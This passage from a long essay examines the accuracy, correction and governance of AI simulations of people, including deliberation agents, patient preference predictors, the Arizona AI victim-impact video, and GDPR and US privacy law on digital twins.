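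Suppose Maria discovers the mistake after ten weeks, when the agent has already repeated it in 20 contributions. She corrects one and the agent updates its memory, so its future contributions should be right. The other 19 continue to affect the results of their deliberations until she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the problem gets worse the more a person uses her agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies "limited visibility", "insufficient control" and "no effective repair" as separate ways such agents fail people.

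Habermolt gives an attentive user good visibility and control. It falls short on repair, which *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes as the ability to undo an action, correct its outcome or obtain a remedy.

### What people notice in simulations of themselves

Two small studies avoided the problem of inattention by having people work directly with their simulations. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents to represent their household energy preferences. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had 16 people examine simulations of how they direct coding agents, the AI systems that write and edit software.

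Fell's participants first completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of each person. In an hour-long video interview, they corrected the description. To test it, they gave their own view on a scenario, such as a cheap tariff that cuts off power for cookers and kettles on winter evenings, and then read the agent's answer. If the two differed too much, GPT-5 revised the description and, if there was time, the agent answered again. Later the participants answered a survey with new scenarios, and Fell had the agents answer it separately.

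Participants mostly added things to their descriptions, such as a health condition that made it dangerous to turn down the heating. Their corrections often toned down praise. One woman questioned whether she was really "calm and emotionally stable". Participants also found substantive errors. Two agents supported a social tariff (a discount for poorer households) although the participants they represented did not, and continued to do so until the descriptions explicitly included a preference for other kinds of help.

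In Kim and colleagues' study, each participant supplied a recording of a past session with a coding agent. A program inferred from it what the person had wanted, what had satisfied them and how they wrote. It then built a simulated user that gave instructions to three different coding agents, for up to three turns each. Participants marked 49% of the simulated messages "Sounds like me", 38% "Partly" and 13% "Not like me". Five people found their simulated selves too formal or wordy. Three said their simulated selves kept insisting on something they would have let go. One kept asking for a live test after the coding agent had explained that it couldn't run one.

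| | Fell | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 UK residents | 16 users of coding agents in the UK and US |
| What they examined | A description of themselves and the agent's answers to energy scenarios | Messages that a simulated self sent to coding agents |
| What they could change | The description, which then changed the agent's answers | Nothing, though they could mark each message |
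| Errors they noticed | Flattery, missing circumstances, wrong positions | Formality, wordiness, needless insistence |
| Overall verdict | 10 of 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well | 13 of 16 agreed that it worded messages like them, and 13 that it made requests and reacted like them |

In both studies, people's overall verdicts were more favourable than the detailed results. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted their simulated selves even though they fully recognised only about half of the messages. That may be reasonable, since a message can be too formal and still contain the right request. The gap in Fell's study is more worrying. On the new scenarios, some agents agreed with their participants every time and others hardly ever did. Agents took strong positions more readily than people did and never chose the neutral option, which people sometimes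 chose. One scenario involved a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its participant took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

### How taking part can produce too much trust

Fell argues that working on the agent made people trust it too much. Participants had tested it on two or three scenarios and fixed the worst answers, so most finished the interview having just seen it succeed. They may have wanted the agent to do well because they had helped build it. They may also have mistaken general statements for personal insight, as people do with horoscopes, and accepted answers that made them look more considerate than their own answers did. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

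Some participants came to agree with their agents. One had supported making the social tariff cheaper at certain times of day because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent objected that some households would struggle to change their habits. The participant was persuaded and said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have helped the participant reach a better-considered opinion, as a good friend might. But the participant credited it with accuracy when it had changed their mind, and anyone who controlled many such agents could shift opinion without people noticing.

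The study can't show how much of the trust came from taking part, because it had no comparison group of people who received finished agents without helping to design them. Fell also warns against treating the final survey as the truth about what participants think, since most had no settled opinion on car charging and might have answered differently on another day. That can explain some disagreement between people and agents, but not why the agents' errors all leaned the same way on car charging or why their answers were much more uniform than people's.

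No participant could have discovered those patterns alone. A user whose agent supports slower charging sees only one debatable answer, while the operator can see that all the mistaken agents made the same mistake. Even if every Habermolt user checked her own agent carefully, the platform would still need to look for errors shared across agents and tell users what it found.

Kim and colleagues did not measure trust directly, but their participants were willing to act on what they saw. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 changed their ranking of the three coding agents, and 11 planned to choose models according to the task. Many had learned that a cheaper model was good enough. The study did not follow up on whether the models served them as well in real work. They had an advantage over Fell's participants because they were comparing the simulation with their own recorded behaviour. Noticing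 that a message is wordier than one's own is easier than noticing that an agent has settled a question one had never considered.

The two studies also handled the simulations differently afterwards. Kim and colleagues deleted the simulated users as soon as the replays were ready, but they keep the replays for two years. They warn that someone could use the same technique to imitate a person without that person's knowledge or consent. Fell gave participants a copy of their agent's description and let them ask to edit or delete it at any time. Most were willing to give general consent to later research if researchers told them about each use and let them opt out. Fell writes that without such contact, agents could be "genuinely human derived, but not subsequently human driven".

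### Accurate agents and unequal influence

A much larger experiment suggests that people want more from a representative than accuracy. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets among AI safety priorities in three ways. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent asked them three questions and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

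Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said themselves. They rated the agents' discussion about as fair as the one they joined themselves. But their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between sending an agent and taking part. One person reported having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Making the agents more accurate probably wouldn't be enough to satisfy participants. If Fell is right, the accuracy ratings may also be too generous, since these participants, like Fell's, judged their agents by general impression.

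The person whose agent was "steamrolled" may have had a point. In separate experiments with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions each person gave an agent. They measured influence as the share of the budget on which the person's preferred allocation matched the group's final one. In the version that used only Google's Gemini models, this share was 6.2 percentage points higher for a person's own group than for groups the person hadn't joined. Each ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, so telling an agent to write 100 words rather than five added about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being in the group. Agents also had more influence if they were told to be less cooperative or to state preferences in numbers, or if they spoke later in each round.

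A user who reads only her own agent's contributions could approve every word and still lose influence to someone with a more long-winded agent. Habermolt reduces this risk by asking agents for short opinions and counting each agent's ranking equally. But Low and Duys admit that someone could enter several agents, or push one towards a more extreme position. Users would need to see how the whole group reached its result, including how many agents each person controls.

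### Ways to repair the record

Low and colleagues propose replacing the agent's single block of notes with separate entries, each linked to the contributions it influenced. The platform could then list the other 19 opinions that relied on the entry on road charges when Maria corrected it. Nobody has tested this on Habermolt. One difficulty is that a language model may be wrong about which notes it used. Another is that an opinion may owe more to the model's tendencies than to any note, as the 36 identical openings suggest, in which case the user would have no entry to correct.

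The platform would also have to decide what to do with the 19 opinions. It could rewrite them all automatically, but the few rewrites that users have reviewed do not inspire confidence. In Fell's study, one participant opposed a social tariff, and the revised agent then opposed a new proposal that included one, although the participant was neutral about that proposal. A safer method would be to suspend the opinions, show Maria the proposed changes on one page and restore each opinion when she approves it. Habermolt already recalculates after a single edit, so it could do the same after 19. It can't undo a decision that somebody has already based on the old result, but it could tell them that the result has changed.

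The right repair also depends on why Maria is making the change. Low and colleagues suggest asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If the agent was wrong, the correction should apply to everything it said on the subject. If Maria changed her mind in June, the opinion from March was accurate at the time, so a closed deliberation should keep it with its date. No one has tested this idea either, and some people would find the choice hard. One of Fell's participants opposed automatic control of appliances until the agent's answer made him realise that he objected only to control by someone else. It isn't obvious whether the agent had corrected him or persuaded him.

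A platform could reduce the confusion by asking for the user's own answer before showing her the agent's. Fell's final survey is the best evidence for such separate checks, because it revealed disagreements that had not come up in the interviews. Habermolt could ask each user one such question a month, drawn from a deliberation her agent had joined. Fell also suggests limiting agents to subjects on which they have matched their users well, or presenting them as advisers. At the start, all of Fell's participants preferred an agent that advised them and acted only with their explicit permission.

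Low and colleagues want more reminders, including prompts while users are already on the site and special alerts for risky actions. There is a little evidence that reminders work. About half of the 15 criticisms on Habermolt came after a single email asking users to review actions with a high risk of misrepresentation, though these numbers are tiny. People who receive too many alerts may also start to ignore them all. Fell's participants liked the idea of an energy agent partly because it would spare them the hassle of managing their energy use, so an agent that constantly asked for their attention would defeat its purpose.

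Agents could instead contribute less often. Low and Duys want them to recognise when they are guessing, and Habermolt could require a topic interview before an agent contributes to anything important. Opinions were less similar after such interviews, which gives this idea some indirect support.

An agent's permission to speak for its user could also expire. If a user had reviewed nothing for, say, two months, her agent would stop joining deliberations and the platform would mark its earlier opinions as unconfirmed. Nobody has tried this on Habermolt, where it might exclude most of the agents. Reported participation would then be much lower, but closer to the number of people taking part.

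## Patients who cannot answer and people who have died

Patients with severe brain damage and people who have died can't correct their simulations, unlike a Habermolt user, who can still correct her agent after ignoring it for months. Other people therefore have to decide what the simulations may say for them. Doctors have good reason to want such simulations because they often have to choose a treatment without knowing what the patient would accept. In Arizona, a dead man's family wanted a judge to hear from him.

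### A model of one patient's wishes

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops at home. Doctors resuscitate her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

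Most people never write a directive, and a directive may not cover the situation that arises. A relative then usually decides. In many countries the relative has to make a "substituted judgment", which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could, even if the relative thinks another option would be better for her.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics to help relatives decide for a patient. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and record details such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what someone like the patient would want. Critics objected that the preferences of other young married women may have little to do with S's own values.

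Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on S's emails, social media posts and health records, and perhaps on her purchases and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. If she had prepared for this, they could add her answers to questionnaires about treatment, or her choices in a phone game designed to reveal her values. They could repeat her medical material more often than her shopping history during training, so that it influenced the model more.

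The P4 would estimate which treatment S would choose, how much say she would want her family to have, and how certain she would be about both. Ideally she would have given permission beforehand. If she hadn't, Earp and colleagues would accept permission from the relative who decides for her.

Earp and colleagues knew of nobody who had built or tested a P4. The closest precedents were models fine-tuned on the writings of academics, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett. These models imitated the academics' arguments convincingly, but that is weak evidence that a P4 could predict medical choices. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), the proposers' reply to all the published criticism they knew of, still describes what the P4 would be like "if realized".

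### How often relatives guess right

The P4 wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Earp and colleagues report that when the medical facts don't favour one treatment, relatives identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance, even in ideal research conditions. This may understate relatives' accuracy. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review that found them wrong in about a third of cases. With two options, being right two-thirds of the time is clearly better than chance, but it is still alarming when the patient's life depends on the answer.

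Even a better predictor wouldn't settle many family disputes. Suppose a future P4 is right three times in four, relatives are right two times in three, and their mistakes are unrelated. For 1,200 patients with two options each, the results would be:

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| P4 right | 600 | 300 |
| P4 wrong | 200 | 100 |

The P4's prediction matches the relative's for 700 patients, and both are right about 600 of them, or 86%. This agreement could comfort relatives, many of whom find the responsibility very distressing. But the two predictions differ for 500 patients, and the P4's is right for only 300 of those. A doctor who overruled a relative because of the P4 would be wrong two times in five.

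The mistakes may also be related. In one version of the proposal, developers also train the P4 on what relatives say about the patient after she loses capacity. The P4 could then repeat a relative's mistake, and the relative would take its agreement as confirmation. In S's case, the prediction might depend on whether the developers had heard more from her husband or from her parents.

### Objections to the predictor

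Some critics argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding only on grounds she herself would have considered. The P4 partly meets this objection because it draws on S's own words, but it might still use a pattern in her shopping to predict that she would refuse feeding. Patients may also care how others reach the decision. S might prefer her husband's guess to a more accurate one from a machine. Earp and colleagues would have the P4 predict such preferences too, but its prediction is poor evidence of whether she would have wanted the P4 used.

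A person's emails may also contain little relevant evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) states a dilemma in its title that could arise here. If S once wrote that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family could read the message themselves. If she wrote nothing relevant, the P4 would have to guess from unrelated material, which the Columbia twins did badly even with 500 answers from each person.

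Some people fall between these extremes because they left scattered remarks about a dying grandparent, their faith or their fear of dependence. For them, a program that showed the family the relevant passages would probably be more useful than one that produced a probability, because relatives could judge for themselves whether S had been joking. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* favours digital tools that help people make their own choices in advance. Such tools are better still because people can check what they have written, but S can no longer use them.

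The hardest problem is that nobody may ever discover a mistake. If a hospital stops feeding S because of a wrong prediction, nothing that happens afterwards will reveal it. Researchers could ask healthy volunteers about imaginary illnesses and compare their answers with predictions by a P4 and by their relatives, but people may feel differently once they are ill. A better test could be to ask patients who recover after intensive care whether the prediction made for them was right, although their recovery might influence the answer. Doctors can reconsider next month if they wrongly continue feeding a patient, but not if they wrongly stop. Months of unwanted treatment are still a serious wrong.

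### Diego, who could have been asked

A hospital that had predictors for unconscious patients might be tempted to use them for conscious ones. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient called Diego, whom a clinic is treating for depression and anxiety. The clinic builds a digital twin of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data, contacts with crisis lines and how he uses his phone. Diego never interacts with it. Before changing his treatment, his care team uses the twin to test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate or shame him, and whether involving his family would help him take his medication or betray his trust.

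Suppose Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the twin predicts that it would help. Bonagiri and colleagues ask whose account should guide his care. The prediction deserves some attention because people misjudge how they will react. A good therapist could tell Diego about it and ask what he thinks. But he may have in mind a harm that the twin doesn't predict, such as what his father might do if he learned that Diego is ill. Even if the twin is right about the medication, Diego should normally decide who knows about his illness.

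Bonagiri and colleagues fear that the therapist will instead treat Diego's disagreement as a symptom that the twin predicted. He would then be unable to correct the twin even though he was in the room. A prediction could also cause the outcome it predicts. If the twin predicts that Diego will drop out, staff may become guarded with him, which could make him trust them less and leave. Or the clinic may correctly predict that he will miss appointments but blame low motivation when the cause is unreliable transport.

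The clinic may not need an ethics board's approval because it is planning treatment rather than doing research, but Bonagiri and colleagues would still require independent review. They would also require the clinic to get separate consent for collecting Diego's data, modeling him, running simulations and sharing the results. The clinic would have to record when a simulation influenced his care and retire the twin if it became outdated. Diego could object that the twin doesn't represent him, and he wouldn't have to prove a technical fault.

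These rules would help Diego a great deal, but several depend on his being able to object, and Bonagiri and colleagues leave open how to govern simulations of people who are incapacitated or dead. One useful rule would be to keep a P4 locked until a doctor has established that the patient can't decide, since some patients who can't speak can still answer by nodding. The P4 would be locked again if the patient recovered.

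### What the judge heard in Arizona

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a red light in November 2021, after Pelkey left his truck and walked towards Horcasitas' car. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Ten people spoke at the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother addressed the court.

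Wales wrote the words, and the AI supplied her brother's face and voice. In her script, the likeness forgave Horcasitas and said that in another life the two men might have been friends. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge. But she did not have the likeness ask for the maximum sentence, which CBS News reported the family had requested.

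The judge, Todd Lang, knew that he was watching AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness began by saying it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work. Yet the script called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

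Lang told the court, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness "genuine" and said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence", as if Pelkey himself had spoken. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

### Why the appeal court threw out the sentence

Horcasitas' lawyer didn't object to the video at the hearing but filed notice of an appeal the same day. Almost 17 months later, on 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and ordered a new sentencing. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to Pelkey, her brother, and because it was consistent with a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read out at the hearing.

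The appeal judges replied that the video presented thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister" as Pelkey's own. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it had. They did allow the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included.

The ruling doesn't depend on whether the script was accurate. Pelkey may well have forgiven his killer, and CBS News reported that nearly 50 letters from family and friends echoed the video's message. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same words herself at the new hearing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." The delivery matters because Lang would hear a sister describe what she believes about her brother, and could decide how much weight to give that belief.

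Wales argues that families need every available means to convey a whole life in a two-hour hearing, and points out that courts once took years to accept photographs. This is a good argument for photographs and home videos, which record things that happened, but a weaker one for a new speech.

The same distinction applies to a P4. If a doctor tells S's relatives that a model estimates a 75% chance that she would refuse treatment, they can still doubt the prediction. If a likeness of S appears on a screen and asks them to let her go, they will find it much harder to doubt, even though the prediction is the same.

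The opinion was the first in Arizona on AI depictions of victims in such statements, and trial courts there can now rely on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a federal judicial panel had also approved a measure that could regulate AI-generated evidence at trial, but Wales played her video in a state court after the trial was over. In early October 2026, the new sentencing still had no date.

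### What could take the place of correction

Advance permission is the only substitute that comes from the represented person. S could have let a P4 use her health records but not her posts, or let it advise her husband but not overrule him. But someone who never writes an advance directive is unlikely to write instructions for a P4. If she did write them, she could directly state her wishes about feeding tubes.

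Pelkey died before most people had heard of such likenesses. Kozlovski (2025), in *Deepfakes and Beyond*, mentions a proposal to let people put a "do not bot me" clause in their wills. Wales has instead recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her family ever needs her voice, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). A family can't tell from such a recording what they may make the voice say, or to whom. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, treat such simulations as tools for specific contexts. On that view, permission to use one to comfort relatives wouldn't extend to using it to address a judge.

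When someone has left no instructions, it matters whether others need the simulation. Somebody has to decide about S's feeding, so consulting a P4 without her permission may be defensible if it improves the decision. Lang could have sentenced Horcasitas without a likeness of Pelkey, and when a simulation isn't needed, silence should count as a refusal.

A named person with a veto could stop a simulation that seemed wrong, but could also use the veto to get the outcome they want. Suppose S's husband holds the veto, is exhausted by her care and stands to inherit her house. If the P4 predicts that she would want feeding to continue, he can block the prediction and then decide to stop the feeding. Her parents might do the reverse because they can't bear to lose her. Even without a veto, a relative who supplies the training data could leave out inconvenient emails. The veto-holder should therefore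 be someone who neither makes the decision nor gains from it, perhaps a friend whom S chose while she was well. Anyone who blocks a prediction should have to record the veto and the reason for it, so that other relatives can challenge it.

In Pelkey's case, Wales was the obvious person to hold a veto, but she may have been a poor check on the script, even if she was sincere, because she had written it and wanted it to move the judge. A friend of Pelkey's with no stake in the sentencing could have insisted on removing the claim to be a true representation, but would still have had to guess whether Pelkey would have offered forgiveness.

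Expiry dates work better for data than for permission. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude old posts that no longer reflect their views. But if S's permission expired after two years, the P4 would become unavailable because she was unconscious and couldn't renew it. Her permission should expire only while she can renew it. Once she can't, regular reviews should replace the expiry date. An expiry date would have done little about Pelkey's video, because the first showing caused the harm, though it could have stopped anyone from using the likeness again at a later hearing.

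Disclosure wasn't enough in the Arizona court, because Lang knew that the likeness was artificial but had no way to work out how far to discount it. Disclosing the use of a P4 would be more useful if doctors and relatives also learned how often the P4 had been wrong in tests, which passages it drew on and what material was missing. They could then give its prediction less weight when S had written little about illness.

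A court eventually undid Lang's reliance on the video, but only because that reliance had harmed someone who could appeal. The docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) lists lawyers for the state, Horcasitas and Pelkey's relatives. Horcasitas, who had killed Pelkey, challenged the words attributed to his victim. If the likeness had won him a lighter sentence, he would have had no reason to complain, and the relatives who made the video would be unlikely to have complained either.

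A review beforehand wouldn't depend on such luck. A judge not handling the sentencing could have read the script and told Wales to deliver it herself. There was little time for that, because even the family's lawyer heard about the video only the night before, according to OPB.

A hospital ethics board could require tests on volunteers before any doctor consulted a P4, and a committee could hear disputes over individual patients. In an emergency, doctors could usually treat the patient before the hearing. S has already been ill for six months, so the committee would have time to find out who chose the emails, who would benefit from each decision, and why her husband and parents remember her so differently. It could still get her wishes wrong, so it should require stronger evidence to stop feeding her than to continue until the next review.

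## What the law lets a simulated person do

Horcasitas could challenge the words attributed to Pelkey because he was a party to the case. Most people misrepresented by a simulation are not parties to a case, so they have to rely on more general laws. The most extensive rights are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since 2018 has applied to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. It protects only living people, and it generally doesn't help American volunteers like Stanford's, who depend on the right to withdraw in their consent terms.

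### The rights in the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. These are the rights that matter most to someone whom an operator has simulated:

| Right | What the operator must do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell people who is using their data, why, for how long and who will receive it | No individual notice if the data came from elsewhere and telling people would take disproportionate effort |
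| Access | Confirm that it holds data about a person and provide a copy | Other people's rights, including trade secrets |
| Rectification | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | The data must be inaccurate or incomplete for their purpose |
| Erasure | Delete data if, for example, the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies | Free expression, legal duties and some research |
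| Objection | Stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue | Doesn't apply if the operator relies on consent, which the person can withdraw instead |
| Automated decisions | Not leave decisions with legal or similarly serious effects to a machine alone | Contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, usually with a right to human review |

Researchers can refuse to erase a person's data if doing so would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. On the same ground, EU countries may let them refuse requests to see or correct the data, and objections to its use. In return, researchers must adopt safeguards, such as replacing names with codes where the study allows it. Privately funded work can count as research, so a company that tests the accuracy of its digital twins may qualify, though one that sells the twins' answers probably doesn't.

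### When a twin or a model is personal data

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments can be personal data, just as facts can, if they relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. Suppose Maria, who lives on the route of a planned bus lane, belongs to a survey panel in the EU. If her AI twin predicts that she opposes the lane, that prediction is very likely her personal data because it is presented as her view, even though she never expressed it.

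Even a guess based on demographics can be personal data once an operator attaches it to a person. Austria's postal company ran an algorithm on people's social and demographic characteristics to estimate which political parties they were likely to favour. One person, who hadn't consented, was upset by the party the company linked them to and sued for €1,000. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must show some damage, though it needn't be serious.

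*EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned opinions that people had actually expressed. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors to comment, then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that an opinion necessarily relates to its author, but that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Board could match the codes to people, while Deloitte might have had no realistic way to do so. Either way, the Board had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who would receive their data.

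The ruling could leave a gap for twins. If a European university published coded interviews, anyone who downloaded them and couldn't identify the speakers might have no duties to those speakers under the GDPR. The university would still have to honor every right in the table but would no longer control the copies. However, a two-hour life story is hard to anonymize, so a company that relied on being unable to identify the speakers would be taking a risk.

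For trained models, the main guidance is Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting data about individuals out of it, by extraction or through queries, is insignificant. A model designed to imitate a person in its training data can't meet this test. One of the Board's examples is a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice, and the same reasoning should cover a model fine-tuned on Maria's interviews to mimic her opinions.

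A model trained on thousands of people's answers to predict those of strangers might well be anonymous, in which case Maria couldn't use the GDPR to have her contribution removed. If the developer trained the model unlawfully, a regulator could order the developer to delete the data or even the model, but Maria could only ask the regulator to do so.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one amendment, information would not necessarily be personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. That would have made it easier for firms that hold coded twins to argue that they have no duties to anyone under these rules.

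In the position they agreed in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026, national governments refused to change the definition of personal data and added standards for coded data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But the position also clarifies the legal grounds for training AI on personal data, and would permit some training on sensitive data, with safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the position to be controversial. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament still has to agree its own position before the institutions can negotiate a final text, so the existing rights remain in force.

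### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate

Maria in fact supports the bus lane. Whether she can have her twin's answer corrected probably depends on how the operator has recorded it.

| What the file contains | Is it inaccurate? |
|---|---|
| "The model gives a 70% chance that Maria opposes the lane" | Probably not, if the model did give that figure |
| "Maria opposes the lane" | Yes, if the purpose of the file is to record her views |
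| "I oppose the lane because of my asthma", under Maria's name | Yes, because she neither holds the view nor gave the reason |

None of the court cases involved a digital twin, but *Nowak* gives some guidance. The judges held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate can't have his wrong answers corrected afterwards, because they accurately show what he knew at the time, but he could demand a correction if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts. A researcher could similarly defend a twin's wrong answer because it accurately shows how well the model predicts Maria. A town council couldn't use that defence if it kept the same answer as a record of residents' views.

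EU regulators took a similar approach to probabilities in their guidelines on profiling, last revised in 2018. In their example, a surgery's computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease, because it may be statistically correct. The patient can still add a statement to the file.

Operators can easily use this loophole by storing the 70% and letting clients conclude that Maria opposes the lane. But if a model gives 1,000 people a 70% chance of opposing the lane and only 400 do, the figure is statistically wrong. Maria can't show this from her own case, but a regulator could require the operator to test it.

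Correcting the twin also gives the operator more accurate information about Maria. To prove that the twin is wrong, she has to disclose what she really thinks, possibly about something she had chosen not to discuss.

### Decisions about a person

The rules on automated decisions can entitle people to an explanation as well as a correction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know how the credit firm had used the data to reach its result. The firm might, for example, show how different data would have changed the result, but a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. If the firm claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court would have to weigh the competing interests.

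An operator could explain a twin's answer in much the same way, by removing passages from Maria's transcript and repeating the question until the answer changes. But Maria has a clear right to such an explanation only if the answer leads to an automated decision about her. Under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, producing a score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Maria would have a good case if a bank refused her a loan because her twin seemed likely to miss payments. If a council cancelled the bus lane because simulated residents opposed it, she would have no case under these rules, since the decision would not be about her.

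### Three people with very different rights

Maria is in the best position of the people in the earlier cases. The polling firm must tell her at the interview that it will build a twin and who will receive the data. She can obtain her transcript, the notes a model inferred from it, and any stored answers the firm can link to her. If she withdraws consent and the firm has no other legal ground for keeping her data, it must delete the data. It must also tell everyone it shared the data with about the deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

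Maria can't use her right of access to read her twin's answers if the firm hasn't kept them. The GDPR doesn't expressly require the firm to log everything a twin produces, and the firm could cite the regulation's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary as a reason to delete the answers. Earlier uses also remain lawful if she withdraws her consent, so a client who acted on the twin's answers last year doesn't have to reconsider.

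Tomás, whose posts a university copied to build a clone, formally has nearly the same rights. The GDPR still protects public posts, although posting publicly can make it easier for researchers to use sensitive data such as political opinions. Because the university's researchers didn't rely on his consent, he can object, and they must stop unless they have strong enough grounds, such as a research task in the public interest.

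But Tomás has to know about the clone to do any of this. The researchers may decide that writing to thousands of users would take disproportionate effort and put a notice on the university's website instead. He is unlikely to see it, and he can't send access requests to every university in Europe. If he finds the study, he could give the researchers his username to help them find his clone, but that won't work if they have destroyed the link between the two.

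The older woman who books clinic appointments online has none of these rights against the simulation in which 95% of her age group used the telephone. The health department holds no data about her in that simulation, so it has nothing to disclose, correct or erase. The GDPR allows non-profit groups to bring complaints on people's behalf, but a group would still need to show that someone had violated a person's data protection rights.

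If the department copied the finding into her patient record as "prefers telephone", the entry would be personal data, and plainly inaccurate. She could then have it corrected, but she still couldn't book online, because the department had withdrawn that option from everyone over 65.

### American privacy and likeness laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly protect consumers in their dealings with businesses. California's law is unusually helpful on predictions because it counts inferences about a consumer's preferences, attitudes and behaviour as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile. A 2024 amendment clarifies that information inside an AI system can also count. A Californian could therefore ask a company what its digital twin of her predicts.

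She could do less about the answer. California's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which probably excludes what the business inferred about her. The law exempts non-profit universities and much of what people make public, so it would give Tomás very little. Individuals can sue under it mainly over data breaches, and they depend on a state agency or the attorney general to act on most other violations.

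Most laws on digital likeness concern how a person looks or sounds. *Illusions of Control* (Binker Cosen, 2026) quotes New York's definition of a digital replica as a simulation of someone's voice or likeness so close that a layperson couldn't readily tell it from the real one. Definitions in California and Illinois also emphasise realism and confusion. A text that falsely gives Maria's opinion of a bus lane doesn't look or sound like her, so these definitions don't cover it.

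Binker Cosen proposes a broader definition. A digital replica would be any lasting, reusable system that refers to a specific person and can produce voice, appearance, behaviour or expressive style without that person's involvement. It wouldn't have to deceive anyone. The definition would cover most digital twins, including those that comment on subjects the person never addressed, but it wouldn't cover synthetic respondents.

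### Grammarly's unwilling experts

A false opinion is easier to challenge when a company sells it under someone's name. In 2025 the writing-software company Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users AI-generated comments "inspired" by well-known writers and academics. These people included Stephen King and Steven Pinker, but also obscure scholars and people who had died. None appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

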